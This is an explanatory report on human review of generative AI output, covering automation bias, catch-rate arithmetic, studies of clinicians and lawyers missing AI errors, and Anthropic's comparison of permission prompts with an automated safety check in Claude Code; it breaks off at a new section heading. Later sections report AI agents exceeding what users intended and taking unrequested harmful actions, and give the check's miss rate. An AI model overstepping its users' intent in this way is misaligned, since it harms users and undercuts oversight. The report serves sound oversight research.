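# Human review of generative AI in deployed systems: mode indicators, review queues and the roles people are given

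## What human-AI configuration means and why people stop checking

Generative AI systems produce text, code, images and other content on request, and some also take actions, such as issuing a refund. Organisations that use these systems for consequential work usually have people review the output, correct it and decide whether it goes out. How well this works depends partly on how often the system is wrong, and partly on whether people keep checking after weeks in which almost everything they checked was right.

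For example, when a customer writes to an online retailer about a missing parcel, a language model might draft the support team's reply from the message and the order record. The draft joins a review queue, the list of drafts waiting for a member of staff. The retailer's service target for the queue is that staff decide 95% of drafts within four hours. They do this on a workbench, the screen and tools they use to receive, check, edit and release drafts. A banner at the top with the words "Drafts only" is a mode indicator. It shows the current operating mode, which determines what the system may do and when it must ask a person. In another mode, the same system might send routine replies itself and hold back only those that promise money. A person who mistakes one mode for the other may skip a check that nobody else will make.

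In this arrangement, a reviewer reads the draft. A large refund might also need an approver, who has the authority to release it, and a supervisor is responsible for the whole queue.

### The NIST definition

Human-AI configuration is the way an organisation arranges work, information and authority between people and an AI system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the phrase more narrowly, for the ways such an arrangement goes wrong. The 2024 generative AI profile (AI 600-1) of NIST's voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* lists it as one of twelve risks, covering arrangements and interactions that can lead a person to treat the system inappropriately as human, or to experience "algorithmic aversion, automation bias, over-reliance, or emotional entanglement".

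Aversion and over-reliance are opposite failures. People who know their own field well may know little about AI systems, and NIST warns that they may avoid these systems without good reason and so lose the benefit. On the support team, an averse reviewer would delete every draft and write the reply from scratch. Over time, as the technology becomes more reliable, people may rely on it too heavily or rate its output above that of other sources without justification. Emotional entanglement is attachment to a system such as a companion chatbot, and has little to do with review queues.

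Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance means rejecting or ignoring right ones. The same reviewer can do both, for example by approving a wrong delivery date and then rewriting a correct explanation of the returns policy.

The NIST text presents over-reliance as an example of automation bias, which blurs a distinction between the two that matters to anyone designing a review process. A footnote also suggests putting human-AI configuration under "misuse by humans", together with malicious use. That category fits poorly because the risk often begins with whoever designed the review queue.

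As of June 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still listed the July 2024 version of the profile. It also carried a notice that the parent framework, published in January 2023, was being revised, so the definition may change.

### Complacency, bias and justified trust

Suppose a model drafts a message saying that a refund will arrive in three days, but the order record gives ten. One reviewer approves the draft without opening the record. This is automation complacency, which means checking a system less than the task requires because it usually works. Another reviewer opens the record and notices the discrepancy, but leaves the draft unchanged, assuming the model has picked up a newer rule. This is automation bias, which means deferring to a system's output in place of one's own judgement or other evidence. The customer gets the same false promise in both cases. Putting the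 record next to the draft might help the first reviewer, but it would not help the second, who had already read the record and deferred to the model.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) is the standard review of both phenomena. They found that complacency affects novices and experts alike and that simple practice does not overcome it. Under automation bias, people fail to act because the system raised no alert (errors of omission) or follow a wrong recommendation (errors of commission). It also occurs in experts, and it affects teams as well as individuals. Training and instructions do not prevent it. They concluded that complacency and bias overlap, with attention central to both. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the underlying studies came from aviation, medicine and military work, so applying the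 findings to office work requires some care. They at least suggest that reminding people to be vigilant is a weak control.

However, leaving a draft unread is not always complacency. Complacency means checking less than the task requires, and some tasks require almost no checking. Trust is justified when a person checks as much as the error rate and the stakes call for. Telling justified trust from complacency therefore requires counting how often the system makes errors and how often people check its output.

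### What a reviewer sees in a day

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs shown to reviewers that they stop or correct. An escaped error is a wrong output that passes review. If the support system produces 500 drafts a day and 4% of them are wrong, 20 wrong drafts enter the queue. At a catch rate of 60%, reviewers stop 12 of them and 8 reach customers:

500 × 0.04 × (1 − 0.60) = 8 escaped errors a day

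The error rate and the catch rate matter equally here. If the supplier halves the error rate to 2% but the catch rate falls to 20%, customers still receive 8 wrong replies a day.

The same arithmetic shows why a slipping catch rate is hard to notice from inside the queue. With 500 drafts a day and 4% of them wrong:

| Catch rate | Errors caught per day | Escaped errors per day | Drafts read per error found |
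|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 2 | about 28 |
| 60% | 12 | 8 | about 42 |
| 30% | 6 | 14 | about 83 |

Reviewers know only about the errors they find. If they catch 30% of errors, a system that is wrong 4% of the time appears to be wrong only 1.2% of the time. The more errors they miss, the more reliable the system looks and the less review it seems to need. Customer complaints could break this cycle, but only if someone passes them back to the people who approved the replies.

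### When checking pays, and for whom

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how much checking is enough using search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden objects. A draft is wrong with probability q. If it contains an error, the time needed to find it varies randomly around an average of κ minutes, and V minutes of checking will find it with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), called the catch rate. Repairing a caught error takes R minutes. An error that escapes takes up c minutes later, often of somebody else's time.

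Someone who wants to keep the total number of minutes low should go on reading for as long as another minute of reading saves more than a minute. Early minutes are the most valuable, because an error that has survived a long search is probably not there. Working this through gives a threshold error rate:

q† = κ / (c − R)

When the error rate q is below the threshold q†, checking takes more time than it saves. Above it, the best checking time is κ × ln(q/q†), where κ is the average time needed to find an error. Lijo's example assumes an average of 5 minutes to find an error, 10 minutes to repair it and 600 minutes of trouble if it is missed, which puts the threshold at about 0.85%. At the support team's 4% error rate, a reviewer should spend nearly 8 minutes on each draft and would catch about 79% of the errors. The expected total for checking, repairs and later trouble is then about 13 minutes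 a draft, compared with 24 minutes if the reviewer approves everything unread.

So a reviewer who stops reading because the error rate really is below the threshold has done nothing wrong, but it is hard to know that the rate is that low. In the same example, Lijo calculates that 352 carefully audited drafts in a row must be clean before anyone can be 95% confident that the system has reached that level. People decide to trust a tool on much weaker evidence, roughly 20 good drafts in a row, which a system that is wrong 4% of the time will still produce about 44% of the time.

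The model also predicts that, above the threshold, the share of all drafts that are wrong and get past a well-informed reviewer stays the same however good the system is. If the error rate falls from 4% to 2%, the right response is to spend less time checking, and escaped errors stay at about 0.85% of drafts. We should therefore expect sensible people to check somewhat less as the system improves. At first, a better system shortens review without reducing escaped errors. This result depends on the assumed search curve, and Lijo found that under other curves the escape rate does not stay constant. A more robust prediction is that people who believe the system is better than it is will work faster and let more errors through. So far, this has been tested only on AI reviewers. When Lijo told an AI reviewer that the drafting system erred one-tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked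 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

All of this assumes a reviewer who counts everyone's minutes, which real reviewers have little reason to do. Checking takes their own time now, while a missed error takes up the time of a customer or a colleague in another department later. Suppose that only 40 of the 600 minutes fall on the reviewer. For the reviewer, the error rate above which checking is worthwhile then rises from 0.85% to about 17%, so at a 4% error rate, approving without reading saves them time. They don't have to be lazy or irrational to stop checking. At a 60% catch rate, 41 checks out of 42 find nothing, and when a check does find an error, all the reviewer gets is a draft to repair.

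For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted output without evaluating it. After repeated successes, participants saw less value in checking. One recalled examining the system's work at first, then handing the task over once it was evidently doing a good job. Some participants knew they had stopped checking, while others found out only when something went wrong, as when an AI cited an article that did not exist. Twelve interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but in the experiment that followed, programmers missed more than half of the hidden defects, usually while confident in their work.

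Knowing about the danger does not seem to make people start checking again, either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 73% (147 of 201) of software developers who work with AI coding agents knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving these agents. Those developers did not report approving the agents' actions any more carefully than the rest.

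One recent result fits less well with the idea that people gradually learn to stop checking. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluated a system that helps researchers carry out systematic literature reviews and has mandatory human checkpoints before the AI's output is accepted. After only a short interaction, with no long run of successes to go on, 34.9% of the 63 participants reported that they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking. This was stated intent, not observed behaviour, but it suggests that some reviewers never start checking.

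### Older automation

The problem is much older than generative AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about operators of industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that designers automate a process because they regard the human operator as unreliable, but then leave the operator to monitor the machine and do whatever the designers could not automate.

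Bainbridge gave several reasons to expect human monitoring to fail. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms can take over that part of the job, but someone has to notice when the alarms stop working, and operators do not monitor equipment effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Plants tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but people could write down numbers without noticing what they were.

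A deeper difficulty is that the operator cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules, because the plant installed it to decide faster than a person and take more into account. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how reliable it is for assessing them. The operator also gets worse at the job, because skills fade without use. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

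Only some of this applies to a support queue. The half-hour limit concerns watching a display on which nothing happens, whereas each draft gives the reviewer something new to read. A reviewer can also stop and open the order record, which the operator of a running plant may have no time to do. The point about the logbook applies almost unchanged, because a compulsory tick-box for "I have verified the facts" encourages the same empty compliance. The point about skill also applies, since a reviewer hired after the model arrived may never have written a reply unaided. Bainbridge also recorded the opposite failure, in an earlier study where a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer too. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited the argument with case studies from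 three domains and found that the ironies remained, although technology had become faster and more reliable.

Bainbridge's case rested on plant experience and vigilance research. The first direct experimental evidence came from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability (the percentage of malfunctions it detected) stayed constant at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between low and high every 10 minutes.

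After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures than the people with varying reliability. The steadiness itself seems to have made them less alert, since the constant condition included a routine that was consistently poor. The effect also depended on having other tasks. When watching the systems was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference.

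That second result is probably more useful for planning a review process. Someone who approves drafts between phone calls is in the position of the participants who were also steering and managing fuel, while someone who spends half an hour only reviewing drafts is closer to the condition in which complacency did not appear. The experiment doesn't show what happens over a full shift, because its sessions ended at 30 minutes. Its failures were also malfunctions in a simulated aircraft, which are very unlike a wrong sentence in a well-written email.

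### What generative AI changes

Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems should "fail obviously", but generative AI often does the opposite. NIST uses the word "confabulation" for false content that a system presents with confidence. It happens because models produce output that approximates the statistical patterns of their training data, which may or may not be true. The output can include invented reasoning or citations that support the wrong answer. A human colleague who has not understood a case often gives a vague or clumsy reply, which experienced reviewers learn to check more slowly, but a model's wrong drafts can be as polished as its right ones. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* takes as a premise, without testing it, that fluent explanations make language models' advice more credible. If so, fluency would push reviewers towards deference as well as inattention.

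Open-ended output is also harder to check than a reading on a gauge. Bainbridge proposed showing a gauge's target value next to the actual one, but a reply to a customer has no single correct form. The reviewer has to pick out each factual claim, find the relevant record and compare the two, then think about what the draft left out, with nothing on the page to compare. NIST regards confabulation as a particular concern for long answers to open-ended prompts and for subjects that need expertise or a lot of context. In Lijo's model, these difficulties raise κ, the average time needed to find an error, and therefore the error rate at which reading stops being worthwhile.

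A model can also fill a queue faster than people can read it. Suppose an error in a support draft takes only one minute to find on average. By Lijo's search curve, a 60% catch rate then needs 55 seconds of checking per draft, or 7.6 hours a day for 500 drafts, which is roughly one full-time reviewer with no breaks. A 90% catch rate needs 19 hours. If the retailer doubles the number of drafts and keeps the same staff, reviewers must work longer or spend less time on each draft, and the approval count will not show which they did. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same criticism of software teams that report large amounts of AI-written code passing through human gates. The amount does not show the depth of review, the defects that escaped, or whether the human gate ever changed a verdict. The paper adds that a workflow can include a person who sees too little, arrives too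 late, has no practical way to check the work or lacks the authority to stop it.

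## How often people miss errors in AI-generated work

The study most similar to the retailer's support queue is a simulation in which Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors notice errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Many US patients write to their doctor through an online portal, and more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help with the replies, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

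PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarises a study of 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. Each physician reviewed AI-generated drafts of replies to 18 patient messages, editing them where necessary before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination, a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

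At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. On average, they missed about two thirds of the four wrong drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% sent it unchanged, so at least a fifth of the physicians edited each wrong draft but left the error in. Edits were therefore not reliable evidence of careful checking.

Only five physicians noticed the ketoacidosis, so danger to the patient did not make an error easier to spot. Afterwards, 90% of the group said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

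The figures are rough because so few people took part. If 7 out of 20 physicians catch an error, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 57%. The simulation also had no group writing replies without AI, so physicians may have misjudged some of the missed cases anyway.

### Wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, which ran from June to August 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional reference sources. Half of the physicians got the model's sound recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the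 recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% in the group with unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group with flawed advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These scores appear to average all six cases, three of which came with sound advice in both groups, so the drop on the three altered cases was probably about twice as large.

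Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped, only that it was not enough. *From model failure to system harm* cites a larger randomised study with a similar result. Among 457 clinicians, an AI system with a systematic bias lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations did not significantly protect them from following its wrong advice.

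A person who agrees with a wrong AI answer may have made the same mistake without the AI. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant generated possible diagnoses during every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases if they could see it and 38.8% if they could not. The difference was not statistically significant, and the AI raised accuracy overall. Both people and models make mistakes on hard cases, so a study that reports only how often people agreed with wrong output will exaggerate the AI's influence. For someone running a review queue, these errors still matter whether or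 not the AI caused them, because the customer gets a wrong answer.

### What people report about their own checking

Surveys cover more occupations than these experiments, but they record what people remember or are willing to admit. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in their own ability to do the task reported more. Respondents said time pressure, the scope of their job and unfamiliar subjects made it harder to think critically. They also tended to simply rely on the AI for routine or low-stakes tasks.

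The survey can't establish whether people check less because they trust the tool, or trust it because months of checking found few errors. Lee and colleagues also point out that a person who leaves AI output unedited may have thought carefully before deciding to.

In early 2026, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a large Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week. These regular users estimated that they checked 70% of its outputs line by line, though this does not mean they caught 70% of the errors. 64% of them had found at least one error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted AI more tended to check less, although the relationship was modest.

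Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States and found that the public was well aware that AI makes mistakes. Many said they checked the output, for example against other online sources. Surveys like these help to explain why people skip checks, but designers should not use them to estimate what share of errors people catch.

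A randomised experiment outside medicine, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, supports part of what Lee's respondents said. The 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions, and they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. On a workbench, a reviewer who can approve with one click but must fill in a form to reject will therefore probably reject less.

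### Invented citations in signed filings

On 18 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a prestigious Wall Street law firm, wrote to a New York bankruptcy judge about an emergency motion, filed nine days earlier, that contained citations and quotations an AI tool had made up. The firm made about 40 corrections across several documents, some of which fixed mistakes people had made.

Sullivan & Cromwell required its lawyers to complete two training modules and tracked whether they did. Its office manual told them to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026). They were also supposed to check every AI-generated citation independently before anything left the firm. Andrew Dietderich, the partner who signed the firm's letter of apology to a bankruptcy judge, admitted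 that they had not followed these rules. The firm's ordinary citation review, which covered all its legal work, also missed the invented citations. Opposing counsel at Boies Schiller Flexner eventually spotted the problems, according to Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*.

The failure of the ordinary review matters more for design than the broken rules. An invented court case is among the easiest errors to confirm, because anyone who looks it up will fail to find it. Opposing lawyers, who had a strong reason to check, found the problems.

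Wilbur also mentions a Canadian case in which the reviewer may not have known there was AI output to check. A Calgary lawyer had banned AI tools at the firm but filed a written argument, drafted by an outside contractor, that contained invented citations. The Alberta Court of Appeal held that the lawyer "bears ultimate responsibility" for them, so the ban did not remove the need to check the contractor's work.

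*Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) noted in April that a database of similar court incidents had grown from around 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. Many of the incidents involve small firms or people representing themselves. The total is a poor measure of how often people miss errors, because it leaves out invented citations that lawyers removed in time and those that no one has noticed.

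### What raises or lowers the miss rate

Expertise helps, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated this share of the mammograms correctly:

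| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers still read the mammogram correctly more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they got most of these mammograms wrong. When the suggestion was right, readers at all three experience levels performed almost identically, so a manager who saw only those cases could not tell the groups apart.

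Forming an answer before seeing the AI's may also help. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people made an identification, saw AI advice and could then change their answer. Cadets at West Point, the US military academy, switched to wrong advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the general public. These rates look far better than those for the physicians handling messages, but they count only people who abandoned an answer of their own. A reviewer in a queue usually reads the draft before forming an answer.

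The evidence on workload is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, then saw an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement about whether the figure was above 25% because the AI was wrong. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but it did make their estimates less accurate. The experiment tested short bursts of pressure, whereas reviewers facing an overfull queue may stop reading properly at all. Tate and Yang's *'Like drinking from a firehose'* reports from an industry panel that AI can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, while the expert reviewing it needs hours. It also reports that reviewers who can't keep up sometimes "let it go". This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the reading-time calculation for the support queue.

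A system's good record can also make its later mistakes harder to notice. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported deliberation. When the guidance was later wrong, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. The mammogram experiment similarly built up trust with ten good suggestions before the errors began, but it had no comparison group that didn't see those suggestions.

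People take more care when the stakes are high only if they recognise that they are. Lee's respondents said they thought less critically about low-stakes tasks, which suggests that they save their effort for work that looks important. But the draft about the sick child looked like routine advice on a stomach bug, because the error made the situation seem less serious than it was. So a retailer can't assume that reviewers will slow down for dangerous drafts unless something other than the draft itself marks the danger.

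The kind of error also matters, though no study here ranks the kinds reliably. Omissions are common, and they leave nothing on the page to check. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports on a Dartmouth University study that used 146,000 real patient conversations to compare AI drafts with what physicians would write. The drafts often left out follow-up questions, ran too long, and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Reviewers can also miss visible errors. In Biro's simulation, at least 13 of 20 physicians missed the misspelt medicine.

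The format of a model's answer can affect how often people miss its errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, some with help from GPT-4. When the model gave a single diagnosis and it was wrong, the radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases, and in about 30% when the model explained its reasoning step by step. When it listed five possible diagnoses and its first choice was wrong, they gave that same wrong diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases. The format may not explain the whole gap, because the model did not make its mistakes on exactly the same cases in each format and some radiologists would have reached the same wrong diagnosis alone.

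Warnings about a particular case may help more than general advice to be careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy record and, for each case, a traffic-light rating that averaged the verdicts of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The trial tested both cues together, so it does not show which one helped.

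### Right answers that people reject

Reviewers can also reject correct output. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) asked 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult written cases. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise. In 178 instances, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right. Doctors corrected their answer in 85 of these (48%) and kept a wrong answer in the other 93.

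Doctors rarely made the opposite mistake, with only 1 of 69 correct first answers becoming wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 seems to include cases where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor, so the figure probably overstates the doctors' resistance to bad advice. Doctors with AI included the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for doctors without it and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. Looking only for overreliance in this trial would have missed that the doctors rejected about half of the help they needed.

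This pattern is common well beyond medicine. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI outperformed people alone in 85% of the studies. On average, though, the combination did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone, especially on tasks that involved making decisions. Approving or rejecting a draft is this kind of task. Because the average shortfall was small, the combination may have beaten both in some experiments, but a designer should not count on that.

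People sometimes have good reason to use few AI drafts. In live pilots of AI-drafted patient replies, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. Time savings were inconsistent. If most drafts need rewriting, ignoring them may be a sensible way to save time. To tell whether low use is underreliance, someone has to check how much of the rejected text was correct.

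### From the laboratory to daily work

Real reviewers probably catch more errors than participants in experiments do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine gave online crowd workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of professionals doing work close to their real jobs found much weaker bias or none.

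*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by doctors who had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which is evidence that the doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale. The comparison does not show how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors would have caught.

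But Biro's physicians were also professionals doing a familiar task, and they missed two thirds of the wrong drafts. Daily work also has disadvantages. In the simulation, 22% of the drafts were wrong, and the physicians stopped after 18 drafts. The diagnosis trials planted errors in half of the cases. In a support queue where 4% of drafts are wrong, reviewers see errors much less often and keep reviewing for months. Newer models make fewer mistakes than those in most of these studies, so errors are rarer still. Biro and colleagues suspected that seeing mostly sound drafts had already made the physicians in their simulation less vigilant.

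Some of these influences raise the detection rate and others lower it, and no study here measures their net effect. For a first plan, it seems reasonable to assume that reviewers will catch between a third and a half of wrong drafts. Biro's simulation supports the lower figure, and the experiment in which programmers missed more than half of the hidden defects suggests that even the upper one may be too high. Reviewers will do better in some queues, especially where they can check a delivery date against an order record in seconds. At the assumed rate, 10 to 13 of the support team's 20 wrong drafts a day would reach customers.

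## Choosing which outputs and actions a person must approve

If reviewers catch only a third to a half of the wrong drafts they read, an organisation has to decide where their review is most useful, considering what the system does as well as what it writes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* draws this distinction for coding agents, which write and run software for a developer, and notes that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the finished code. A support reviewer can miss actions in the same way, because a well-written reply doesn't show that the system has also changed the delivery address.

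### The options

The most obvious arrangement is for a person to approve every output or action. Nothing goes out unseen, but work stops until the person responds, and each request takes up some of their limited attention.

A person can instead approve the system's plan, then let it carry out the steps. The argument for this is that early mistakes spoil the steps that follow. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that fills a shopping basket in 8 steps and gets each step right 87.5% of the time. It completes the whole task correctly only about 34% of the time (0.875⁸). In the paper's experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents, either with one check at the end or with checkpoints along the way. A mathematical model placed the checkpoints to minimise the expected time for checking, finding errors and redoing work. Checkpoints cut the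 average time from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late.

Approving the plan is the earliest possible checkpoint, so these results support using it for long tasks, although Zhou and colleagues did not test plan approval itself. They also measured time rather than harm, and put an error in six of every seven trials. Even after a person approves a plan, the system may depart from it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that agents can stay within every permission boundary and still go beyond what the user intended.

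Under flagged review, a rule or a model picks out items that look risky, and a person reads only those. This concentrates attention, but the reviewer never sees the errors that the filter misses. Reviewing a random sample can reveal those errors, although it stops very few. If the support team reads 25 of its 500 daily drafts, it will see on average one of the 20 wrong ones. Over 20 working days, however, the team could estimate a 4% error rate to within about 1.7 percentage points by carefully reading the 500 sampled drafts. A team that relies on flags therefore also needs to review a small sample of the unflagged items.

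Reviewing outputs after release removes the wait for approval altogether. This works when staff can correct mistakes later, such as a support ticket filed under the wrong heading. It works badly for customer emails, which nobody can recall once the customer has read them. A designer can sometimes allow time to correct errors by holding each email for ten minutes before it goes out. Yan (2026) proposes a similar countdown for an agent's reversible actions in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, but does not test it.

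Finally, an organisation can leave routine approval to an automated check and bring in a person only when the check stops something. Anthropic, which makes the AI coding agent Claude Code, has compared such a check with human approval.

### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Under manual approval, Claude Code shows the user a permission prompt before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, a separate AI model checks actions instead and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment, published in August, in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether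 the tester approved it, but nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

People stopped the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The share that people stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

The check also blocked 137 of the 143 commands that people stopped, and another 800 that a person had approved. People stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through. If both had reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person who sees every prompt would have raised the share of commands stopped by less than one percentage point over the check alone.

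Anthropic also reported that, in ordinary use, people rejected 3% of permission prompts and 39% of plans. The 39% rate suggests that people read plans and form a view of them, but it does not show that they catch more dangers there, since someone may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. The 3% rate is not by itself evidence of carelessness, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly every prompt if nearly all of them were safe.

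By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Without an automated check, these users would often have had no check at all.

### How far the result carries

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the result supports a change that lets customers run it for longer without interruption. With this many testers, the sampling error was only about 2 percentage points either way, so the serious doubts concern the set-up. Testers were not working on their own code, and a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. A developer whose own database was at risk might have read more carefully.

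Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points in a session. Anthropic does not say whether the command's timing was random. If it was not, people who click quickly may have reached 50 prompts more often, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue.

The commands were clearly dangerous, which may have made the automated check look more reliable than it is. In a separate test, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly half to nearly twice that.

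Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so those who choose manual approval may do riskier work. The percentages would also change if the safety systems flagged one kind of session more often than the other.

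In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted that automated checking is better than constantly asking for approval. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results.

Even if developers working on their own code caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would stop about 41%, less than half of what the check stopped. The experiment is much weaker evidence about a reviewer who sees a few consequential items a day and has time to investigate them. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. It also tested the check only on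 an agent's actions, so the results don't show whether a similar check would notice a wrong delivery date in an email. That would depend on whether the check could see the order record.

### When more requests mean fewer catches

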